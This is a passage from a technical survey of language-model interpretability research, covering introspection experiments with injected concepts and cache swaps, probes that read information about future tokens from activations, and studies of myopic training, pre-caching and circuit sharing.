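The transcript was the same in both versions, so the model's verdict must depend on activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it was responsible for the reply. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes bread seem like part of the conversation. The model would then be judging whether the word fits its context, which the altered cache would have changed. Lindsey stresses that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrowly specialised.

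A follow-up used only activations that the model produces by itself. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and matched each with a specific one such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". After the model answered, they asked it whether someone had written the beginning of its answer for it. They replaced the cached keys and values of the user's request with those from the matching request, and left the answer unchanged.

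The swap changed the model's verdict in both directions. When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping the haggis request into the cache made the model wrongly report that the beginning of its answer had been planted. This happened in all eight subject areas for at least one timing of the swap. When the experimenters had planted "Haggis is" after the open request, the same swap made the model miss it. In the five areas they tested this way, the probability of a "planted" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99, then fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even if it came after the whole answer, just before the model began to assess it.

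Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored at the user's tokens. They ruled out one simpler mechanism, in which the model only detects that the planted words were unlikely. Swapping only the component along the model's internal measures of surprise and uncertainty did not change the verdict, while swapping the rest reproduced the whole effect.

But the specific request names haggis, so replacing every cached entry of the open request with entries from the specific one has the same effect on later tokens as replacing the request itself. Having "Describe haggis" in the cache next to an answer about pizza could be enough for the model to reject the answer, whether or not the cache also stores an intention. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the cache when the cache and the visible text differ. Showing that the cache holds an intention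 would require swapping entries between two runs of the same open request in which the model was about to choose different foods.

### What the replications found

Lindsey's best-known experiment directly tested whether a model detects an injected concept. Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best block and strength. None of Lindsey's production models reported an injection in 100 trials with no injection. This experiment is a less clean test of the cache than the Qwen experiment because the injected vector stayed active while the model answered.

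In an independent attempt to repeat the experiment, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model of that generation, never met Lindsey's criteria in 400 trials with two concepts and five injection strengths. The criteria require the model to notice the injection before mentioning the concept, identify the concept correctly and stay coherent. Weak injections had no visible effect on the reply, and strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of gibberish. The attempt used a version of the model compressed to 8-bit weights, which could have affected the result.

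*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) did find that the same model could detect injected concepts. It tested 821 concepts at eight blocks. When the injection was at block 30 of 126, Llama reported it in 31.7% of its coherent replies, and it gave no false positives in 50 control trials. The failed attempt used blocks 70 to 100, where this paper also found little. At block 80, only 0.7% of coherent replies correctly identified the concept, so 400 trials at that depth could produce none. The choice of block probably explains much of the disagreement.

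Lederman and Mahowald also conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and name the right concept only when the injected vector, still active, pushes them towards the word. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Correct names tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones.

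In one experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that only cached entries could carry it into the reply. In Qwen3-235B, detection hardly changed, but for injections in the middle and later blocks the model mentioned the right concept far less often. The cache carried a usable sign that something had happened, but the content mostly did not reach the reply. This is compatible with the bits that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered, since choosing from a list of nine is much easier than naming a concept unprompted, and that team read the choice from an inner block.

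Some of the apparent detection may be a bias toward answering "yes". At many blocks, Qwen3-235B answered "yes" as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at a block where its answers to the two questions differed, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of cases. It answered "yes" more often there when asked about its own injection, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of an effect beyond this bias. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, cited by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, found that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a comparable change to their input.

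Training affects what the models report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models gain the ability to detect injections during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The same stage may also teach them to deny detecting anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Macar and colleagues raised detection in Gemma 3 27B from 10.8% to 63.8% by removing directions linked to refusals, though false positives also rose, from 0% to 7.3%.

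Most of this dispute is about introspection, or whether a model recognises its own earlier state. Lederman and Mahowald object that the Qwen 32B results show only that the effects of an injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. But the memory view is only that later tokens use stored results that the text does not contain, and persistence is enough to show this.

### Reusing the cache

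Engineers have begun to use cached entries as summaries of a text. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged keys and values into compact vectors. These did much worse than a dedicated model at sorting texts by subject, but were good enough for narrower jobs. On a set of mathematics problems, a score computed from the cache ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 64% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 84% for Qwen2 7B. Using the cache to decide when a model should reason at length cut the number of tokens by a factor of up to 5.7, with little loss of accuracy. In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a reward model (a model that scores the steps of a solution) that reads the solver's cache with a single extra token instead of processing the whole text again. It matched or beat a text-based version in most tests, with up to 5,000 times less computation per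 score. Kuang and colleagues attribute this partly to the cache holding more information than text, and it does have far more room per position. But the gain comes from not having to repeat the solver's work. The text and the solver's weights determine the cache, so an evaluator with both, and unlimited time, could learn nothing more from it.

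## What can be read about future words from a present activation

If a model chooses a word before writing it, some activation at an earlier token should encode that word. Researchers have found many activations that carry information about later text, including the next few tokens and the length of the whole answer. These findings do not prove that a model plans, because an activation can carry such information for other reasons.

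### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model with 28 blocks. They used the residual stream at a single position after a single block to try to predict what the model would write beyond the next token. For example, GPT-J's next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New". If "York" can also be predicted from the activation at "in", that activation holds information about more than the next token.

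Future Lens compared four ways of reading the activation. Two were linear maps. One mapped the activation to scores for the whole vocabulary, and the other mapped it to the final residual stream at the later position, which GPT-J's output matrix then decoded. The other two copied the activation into the last token of an unrelated prompt and let GPT-J continue from there. One used a fixed phrase as the prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the other used ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens. The table shows how often each method predicted the token that GPT-J ranked first, using the block where that method did best.

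| Method | One token after the next | Two after | Three after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Fixed prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to the later residual stream | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

The trained prompt was most accurate when it read from the middle blocks, where it was more than twice as accurate as a bigram baseline. The baseline predicts each token from the one before it, using counts of token pairs in the training data.

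The fixed prompt improves with distance while the linear maps get worse, probably because the two prompt methods also receive the tokens that GPT-J generated in between. By the last column they have three real tokens as well as the activation, so a bigram baseline is a weak comparison. The linear maps receive only the activation, so they better indicate how fast the information fades, although they miss anything the activation encodes nonlinearly. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Much of what they recovered may be the rest of a phrase that the model had already begun, such as "York" after "New".

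### Properties of the whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on the activations from which a model produces the first token of its answer, and predicted six properties of the complete answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that appears in a story
- the option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
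- whether the picked option is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual statement matches the truth

The experiments used the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, eight models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

For the chat version of Qwen2, the rank correlation between the probe's predicted length and the actual length was 0.85 (1 would be a perfect ranking). It fell to 0.64 when the probe was trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another. For the number of reasoning steps, the two figures were 0.82 and 0.66. The probes for the other four properties beat random guessing in all the models, and within a model family they scored higher on larger models. The models themselves were poor at forecasting their answers. Base models' estimates of their own answer length barely correlated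 with the actual length, and the chat models' were only slightly better. Dong and colleagues conclude that the activations hold more planning information than the models can put into words.

If a model answers yes-or-no questions in English or French, a probe could predict "oui" merely by detecting that the answer will be in French. To prevent such shortcuts, the prompts asked for an explanation before the answer, so that the opening tokens would not reveal the final choice.

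The prompt alone can still reveal what the response will be like. One multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go if he "wanted to go to where the people were", and one option is "populated areas". Anyone who reads the question can predict the model's choice. A reader can also expect a long answer to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" and more steps for a hard problem than for an easy one. The scores were compared with random guessing, so they don't show whether the activation encodes a decision about the answer or just a good understanding of the question.

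Dong and colleagues also applied the same probes at later points in the answer. Accuracy began high, dropped in the middle and rose again as the animal's name approached. They suggest that the models first form an outline, then attend to local wording, and return to the larger goal near the end. But the probes were trained on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip may only mean that the same information takes a different form in mid-sentence.

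### The next paragraph

In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) had the model write out what an activation contains, rather than predicting one property at a time. They asked Gemma 2 9B for two texts on different topics, one after the other, and saved the activations of every block at the blank line between them. They then copied these activations into a new run whose prompt was only a blank line, and let the model write.

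The copied activations include those of the last block, which reveal the next token. For a fair comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues also ran the model without any copied activations, giving it the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph instead. Across 1,000 texts, they measured the distance in meaning between the new paragraph and the original, where 0 is identical and 1 is unrelated. The average distance was 0.97 with neither activations nor tokens, 0.62 with one token, 0.30 with two tokens, and 0.21 with the copied activations.

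A single position thus revealed slightly more than the first two tokens. On more complicated topics, it often revealed only part of the subject. For example, when the original paragraph was about alternative energy storage, the sample continuations were about alternative energy sources such as solar and wind power rather than storage.

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B, used text in which the topic changes less abruptly. It compared the copying method with a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate decoder turns into text. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, the copying method scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A model given only the first five tokens of the paragraph scored 0.50, and one given nothing scored 0.20. The linear map produced text from at least a related field in 76% of cases, but the details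 rarely matched. The copying method got more details right but was less reliable overall. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole answer from the end of the prompt recovered little beyond the general subject.

When the model wrote the paragraph a second time from the full preceding text, similarity reached 0.82. The preceding text therefore contains far more information about the next paragraph than these methods recovered from the activations, and what they did recover may be a summary of that text.

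Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the new topic appears, again in Gemma 2 9B. Activations copied from tokens before the blank line produced text with a similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They call the model "relatively myopic". The method somewhat favours this result, since a model that continues from a token in mid-sentence will tend to finish the sentence. Still, the model did not need to prepare the second topic earlier. The user's request named the topic, so its keys and values were already in the cache, and the model could fetch them at the blank line.

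In a blog post on this work, also called *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov distinguishes two possible meanings of "planning". In explicit steering, the model represents a later state of the text and moves toward it even after a disturbance. In implicit steering, the model has only well-learned rules for getting from the current state to the next, so a disturbance can send it somewhere else. Pochinkov finds weak evidence for explicit steering in Llama 3.2 3B and fairly strong evidence for implicit steering.

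### Shared information without a probe

Given the facts of a problem, a powerful probe might learn to solve it, and its success would then reflect the probe's ability rather than the model's. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by not training anything to predict future words.

They first compress activations into codes. An encoder maps a large set of activations to one entry in a short list of codes, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the activations from that entry. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and a varied use of the codes, but not the prediction of later tokens, so it gives the encoder no particular incentive to pick out information about them. One code, $A$, summarises everything the model computed on the text so far, in all blocks except the last. This is nearly the same material from which later tokens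 draw through the cache. A second code, $B$, summarises the last block's output at some later position, which determines the model's prediction there. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if the codes are independent, and grows the more one code reveals about the other.

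They applied the method to small models, about the size of the smallest GPT-3, trained on artificial tasks. In the first task, the models wrote strings that follow a formal grammar. The code for the text so far shared the most information with the next prediction, and only about a fifth as much with the prediction ten tokens later.

In the second task, the prompt lists connections between numbered nodes in a network in random order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. Here the information did not fade in the same way. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the code revealed more about the second than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, but also note that the list of connections leaves less uncertainty about the later node.

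Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When a model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations also held information about the other. On short paths, the code shared six to eight times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy, and on long paths 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. So activations can hold information about a possible continuation that the model doesn't write.

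The researchers also compared ordinary next-token training with training to predict several upcoming tokens. The second method hardly lengthened the horizon on the grammar. On long paths, it spread the information slightly more evenly across the positions and raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, but on short paths the ordinary model was a little more accurate (92% against 88%). The researchers report no consistent difference. They also state that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning, and they use it only for comparisons within one task.

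### Events in a story

Tokens may be the wrong unit for measuring foresight in a story, because the same event, such as a marriage, can take one sentence or three pages. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used events instead. They gave four recent open-weight models the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model then marked 23,355 events in the 2,000 stories and gave each one or more labels for what it changed: a character's mind, a relationship between characters, or the outside world. Human annotators checked the events in 30 of the stories and accepted 92% of them by majority vote.

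At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on vectors of the same text from a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. These predictors did not use the activations of the model that wrote the story. The table shows average precision for the next event. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when events with a label are ranked above those without it.

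| Model | Guessing from frequency alone | Best main text predictor | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

In all four models, the probes beat the frequency baseline for at least the next four events, but they reliably beat both main text predictors only for the next one. Beyond that event, the probes find no more than one can predict from the story so far. For example, a quarrel in the text makes a later reconciliation more likely, whether or not the model has planned one. Without the text predictors, the study would have seemed to find plans reaching four events ahead.

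The advantage at the next event holds for these predictors, but a predictor that uses the text better might reduce it. The advantage appears at the end of an event, when the model may be about to begin the next one, so it need not involve words far ahead.

Jung and colleagues then steered with the probe's direction for social events, applying it at every token of a story. In OLMo, at the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma, which had the highest probe scores of the four models, both adding and subtracting the direction lowered the share at high strengths, and much of the text broke down. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how its direction affects the text. The OLMo result also doesn't establish that the model plans, because steering at every token can change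 a story even if the model stored nothing in advance.

### Why a readable future need not be a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding future tokens from an activation is not enough to show planning. In their example, a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model never has to compute any number beyond the next.

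For example, suppose a model continues number sequences, some of which go up in twos and others in fives. To write the next number, the model needs the last number and the step size, so its activations encode both. These also determine the number five places later. A probe trained to predict that later number will learn to combine them, and will succeed even though the model won't compute the number until it gets there.

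Ordinary text has the same structure. The text so far determines the present activation, and if the software always picks the most probable token, the text also determines every later word. The activation and the later word therefore have a common cause, so they can be correlated even if changing the activation wouldn't change the word. Using mutual information doesn't remove the problem. In the counting example it would be high, because the codes for the early and later numbers depend on the same starting point and step. Comparing the probe with a text-only predictor helps, since it shows how much of the probe's score comes from easily readable features of the text. But the comparison can't establish whether the activation influences the later word, because everything in the activation comes from the text.

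Even if a probe finds something more specific than a starting point and a step, such as a representation of the later word itself, the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes decoded unused information, and the unused paths in the network experiment may be an example. Or the model may use the representation only to predict the next token, and its usefulness for later tokens is a by-product. This is the "breadcrumbs" explanation.

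For these reasons, Hanna and Ameisen speak of planning only when the representation causes the model to produce the later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it.

### Swapping the activation

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen applied this test to one of the Dong team's results. They took 1,000 opening sentences from a collection of simple children's stories and asked models to continue each with one sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept only the cases with the four most common animals, which usually left 600 or more, and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt.

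The original finding held up. The probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama 3 8B at every block after the first, where chance is about 0.25. Two of the Qwen3 models came close to 0.6, and the other models stayed below 0.5.

They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. At the last token of the first prompt, they replaced the activations of every block with those from the second prompt, and let the model write. If these activations store the choice of animal, the story should now contain the second animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. The replacement affected Llama 3 8B more than the other models.

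The patch replaced the cached keys and values of one position in every block but left the entries for the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the whole opening sentence. So for most prompts, the experiment rules out a choice stored only at the last token, where the probe had read it. A choice spread over several positions could survive the patch, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that one would have to change all the relevant features to see a strong effect. The model may also store no choice and pick an animal from the opening sentence when it reaches the noun.

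They also consider a plan unlikely here because the text before the animal is named would suit many animals. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", nothing before "fox" points to a fox in particular, since many animals are small and curious.

### Controls for claims about the future

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes three claims: that an activation contains information about a possible future, that the model actively works that future out, and that the result influences what the model does. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. Even the first, which is the most modest, has five requirements: a clearly defined target, a measurement before the model answers, a signal that changes when the experimenter changes the possible future, controls for simpler ways to reconstruct the target, and proof that the instrument can detect such information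 at all. Sion then sets out four contrasts, each of which supports a limited conclusion.

| Contrast | What the experimenter does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Changes an option the model did not choose, and keeps the choice and as much else as possible the same | The signal follows that option |
| Reconstruction | Compares the probe with predictors that see only the prompt, the choice or the candidate answers | The tested shortcuts do not explain the signal |
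| Computation | Varies how much search the task needs and measures how the activations change | A particular kind of internal process is compatible with the data |
| Intervention | Alters the representation and measures the predicted effect | The representation contributes to the behaviour |

To test for reconstruction, Jung's team compared their probes with text predictors, and the probes did better only for the next event. The animal swap tested a prediction by intervention, and the prediction mostly failed.

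Sion's own experiments show how easily a prompt can reveal a probe's target. Gemma 4 31B read descriptions of small networks in which two opening moves lead along separate branches to rewards, and had to pick the better move. The experiments tested whether its activations represent the branch it rejects. In the first version of the task, a probe had to identify the last node of that branch. In all 300 trial networks, this turned out to be the node with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a reader could have found it by comparing a few numbers.

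The revised target was a node in the middle of the rejected branch. In the main test, whose criteria Sion had fixed in advance, the probe succeeded on a pair of matched networks only if it was right in both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, less than the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used a few simple features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. This result is weak evidence about Gemma, because later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even some labels printed in the prompt.

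Even a better probe could use another shortcut, because if it can identify the node on the chosen branch, it can find the rejected one by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of networks in which the model's choice, the two candidate nodes and the vectors for those candidates were bit-for-bit identical, but the correct candidate differed. A decoder given only these inputs must produce the same answer for both networks, so it can be right at most half the time. Any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the activation just before the answer. The decoder reached 52.1%, which was not significantly above 50% (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that Gemma has no representation of the rejected branch, because the result applies only to what this decoder could detect in this task.

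## The view that foresight is a by-product of predicting the next token

When a model reads the first line of a recipe, recognising that the text is about baking helps it predict the next word. The same information will help fifty words later, when the recipe mentions the oven. The model can read it from the cache at later tokens, and a probe could use it to guess some of the later words, even though the model did no extra work to prepare for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis: the features that help most with the present prediction also help most with later ones. The rival hypothesis is pre-caching, in which the model computes and stores features that are likely to be useful later, even if they are irrelevant to the present prediction.

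The two differ in why the model learned to compute a feature, which a probe cannot detect, so Wu and colleagues changed how the model was trained.

### How training can reward preparation

During training, a model predicts every token of an existing text. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The training software calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the total loss (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

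The loss at position $j$ also depends on what the model computed at an earlier position $i$, because attention at $j$ reads the keys and values from $i$. The gradient therefore flows back through attention and changes the weights that produced those keys and values. It never reaches the last block's output at $i$, because no later token can read that output.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post from July 2023, gives the example of a model processing the words "The Eiffel Tower". The next word is almost certainly "is", and predicting it doesn't require the tower's location. But if the text later names the city, the loss at that point trains the model to retrieve the location early.

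To write this down, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights $\theta$. With $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, averaged over the training texts, the gradient of the total loss $\ell$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

with all the copies set equal to $\theta$. The terms with $i=j$ reward work at a position that helps the prediction made there. The terms with $i<j$ reward work that helps a later prediction, and only these encourage pre-caching. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but the larger number doesn't make them stronger. In Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the combined gradient for later predictions was smaller than the one for immediate predictions throughout training.

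The two kinds of reward conflict only if the model lacks the capacity to improve both its next prediction and later ones. Commenters on the 2023 post pointed out that a model with unlimited capacity would never have to make its next prediction worse to improve a later one.

### Training without the reward

Myopic training keeps the terms with $i=j$ and drops the others. The model still reads the cache, and in Wu and colleagues' version it can still learn which parts of earlier residual streams to read. But a later loss can no longer change how the model computes those streams, so anything in them that is useful at a later token is a breadcrumb.

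Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

where the last argument is the copy used at position $i$ and the others are the copies used before it. In other words, if the processing of the past stays as it is, no other weights would make better immediate predictions. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that myopic weights can reach minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach. A large gap means that good predictions need pre-caching. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to myopic weights under certain conditions, but one of these is that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped), which is not true of real language models. Their experiments therefore only estimate the gap.

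The gap describes an architecture and a kind of text. For a particular trained model with weights $\theta^*$, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus,

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \,\right]$$

In this thought experiment, a second model takes over the predictions. It reads the states the first model stored at earlier positions, but doesn't have to store anything useful for later ones. If it predicts much better than the first model, the first model was giving up accuracy on the next token to prepare for later tokens.

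### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which preparation should pay. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

If the switch is off, the answer is the current number. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. Computing sin(10x) for the current number never helps with the current answer, so it can only be useful at later positions.

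The models had two blocks. A model that prepares can compute one sine per position in block 1, then fetch the last ten and add them in block 2. A model that doesn't prepare has to fetch ten raw numbers in block 2 and compute the sum of their sines in a single feed-forward step, which is much harder. The table shows the loss divided by $p$, to adjust for how often the hard case occurs. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

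| Probability that the sum is needed | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

With $p=0.01$, about 90% of the sines are never needed, since $0.99^{10}$ is about 0.90. The model still learned to compute them under ordinary training. The myopic models did little better than always predicting zero.

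Probes confirmed that the ordinary model used the expected method. A linear probe can't calculate the sine itself, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have practically no linear correlation. Before block 1, the residual stream contained only the current number. After block 1, a probe could read the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier numbers. After block 2, it could read those too, and all the sines lay along a single direction, as expected if the model had added them up.

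Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When either number had at most three digits, both kinds of training gave nearly perfect results. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped only the ordinary model.

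### Ordinary text

These tasks show that transformers learn to pre-cache when doing so lowers the loss enough. To measure how much pre-caching matters in ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. To measure the local myopia bonus, they trained a second model that read the ordinary model's frozen states. They also trained a model that could not read earlier positions.

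| Model | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic, reading the ordinary model's states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to the past lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of this reduction, or 94%, without being rewarded for preparing anything. The remaining gap of 0.12 means the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model does, on (geometric) average. The local bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model's current predictions suffer very little. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs account for most of what happens in a model of this size.

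The average doesn't show how the results change within a passage. At the start, the myopic model predicts slightly better than the ordinary one, because it can devote all its capacity to the next token. It soon falls behind as the passage grows and there is more computation from earlier tokens to use. Training used passages of only 64 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about preparation over longer distances.

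Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training in eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible in the largest model. But because training from scratch would have needed more data, they started from existing checkpoints produced by ordinary training. The myopic versions may have kept some pre-cached features from it, which would make the measured gap too small. Part of the gap may also come from suddenly switching to a different kind of training.

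The 2023 post reports the same trend from informal experiments at the AI company Conjecture, where researchers trained ordinary and myopic transformers at four sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia reduced performance minimally at the smallest size and more as the models got larger. The post gives no figures and warns readers not to treat the experiments as strong evidence.

All these models are small and old. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier-scale model, perhaps because it would mean training a very expensive model again in a way expected to make it worse. Since the gap was growing at the largest sizes tested, GPT-2's gap of 0.12 is a poor guide to the gap in current models.

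### A third source of useful features

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a model can learn to store something useful for later even without pre-caching. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training rewards a computation at position 40, the model will tend to perform it at position 12 as well, whether or not it helps there. They call this circuit sharing. Myopic training doesn't remove it, so even a myopic model can store results that don't help with the current prediction.

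For a chosen block and position, they split the gradient into three parts:

- The direct part passes through the residual stream at that point and comes from the prediction made at the same position.
- The pre-cached part passes through the same point but comes from later predictions.
- The shared part doesn't pass through that point at all, and affects it only because all positions use the same weights.

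The three parts make up the whole gradient. To trace where a feature came from, Rofin and colleagues train a model and find the feature with a linear probe. They then repeat the training with the same starting weights and data order, and measure at each step how far each part moves the feature towards its final form.

They tested their reasoning on two toy tasks with two-block models. In both, the model receives ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and then continues the sequence. In Majority, the correct continuation repeats the token that occurred most often. In Conditioned Majority, it repeats the token that most often came right after the token "A". They turned off pre-caching with myopic training, and they turned off circuit sharing by using separate weights for the first ten positions.

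Myopic models solved Majority, with an accuracy of 1.00 when the weights were shared and 0.96 when they were separate. On Conditioned Majority they reached only 0.76 in both cases, compared with 0.99 (shared) and 1.00 (separate) for ordinary training. For Conditioned Majority, the model first has to record at each token whether the previous token was "A", so that block 2 can later find the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next random token, so myopic training does not directly reward making it.

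### A board game with irrelevant squares

The next test used OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello to predict legal moves. The records list only the moves, but researchers had already used probes to read the positions of the pieces from the model's activations. Many pieces have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues counted a square as useful if changing the colour of its piece would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to the model's representation of the squares. Positive numbers mean that the part helped.

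| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The model still learned these squares, though less well, because the other two parts both helped. The shared part probably helped more than the pre-cached one, so a model can represent something irrelevant to its next prediction mainly because the same computation is useful elsewhere. The figures come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

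### Children's stories and Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-block language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one in GPT-2, although the models were much smaller, but the texts differed and training lasted only 1,000 steps. The two teams describe different forms of myopic training. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the matrices that turn earlier residual streams into keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues block the gradient before it reaches those matrices. The myopic models trained by Rofin and colleagues may therefore be worse at reading the past as well as at preparing for the future, which would make the gap larger.

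Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones. In ordinary models, these features came mainly from the direct part of the gradient. The exception was a feature that tracks how far into the original story a token lies. In the two middle blocks, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching but needs it for coherent text.

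They could not retrain a full-sized language model, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, they estimated the balance from the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For each feature, they chose texts in which it was strongly active, removed it at one token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The text stayed the same, so any effect on later predictions had to travel through attention. Their measure is

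$$Q = \frac{\text{change in all later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}$$

A high $Q$ suggests that a feature is pre-cached, and a low $Q$ suggests that it is direct. Among 14,565 features, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features at both extremes often concerned code or the formal structure of text. The feature with the highest $Q$ was for class and method definitions in programs, which can matter many lines later.

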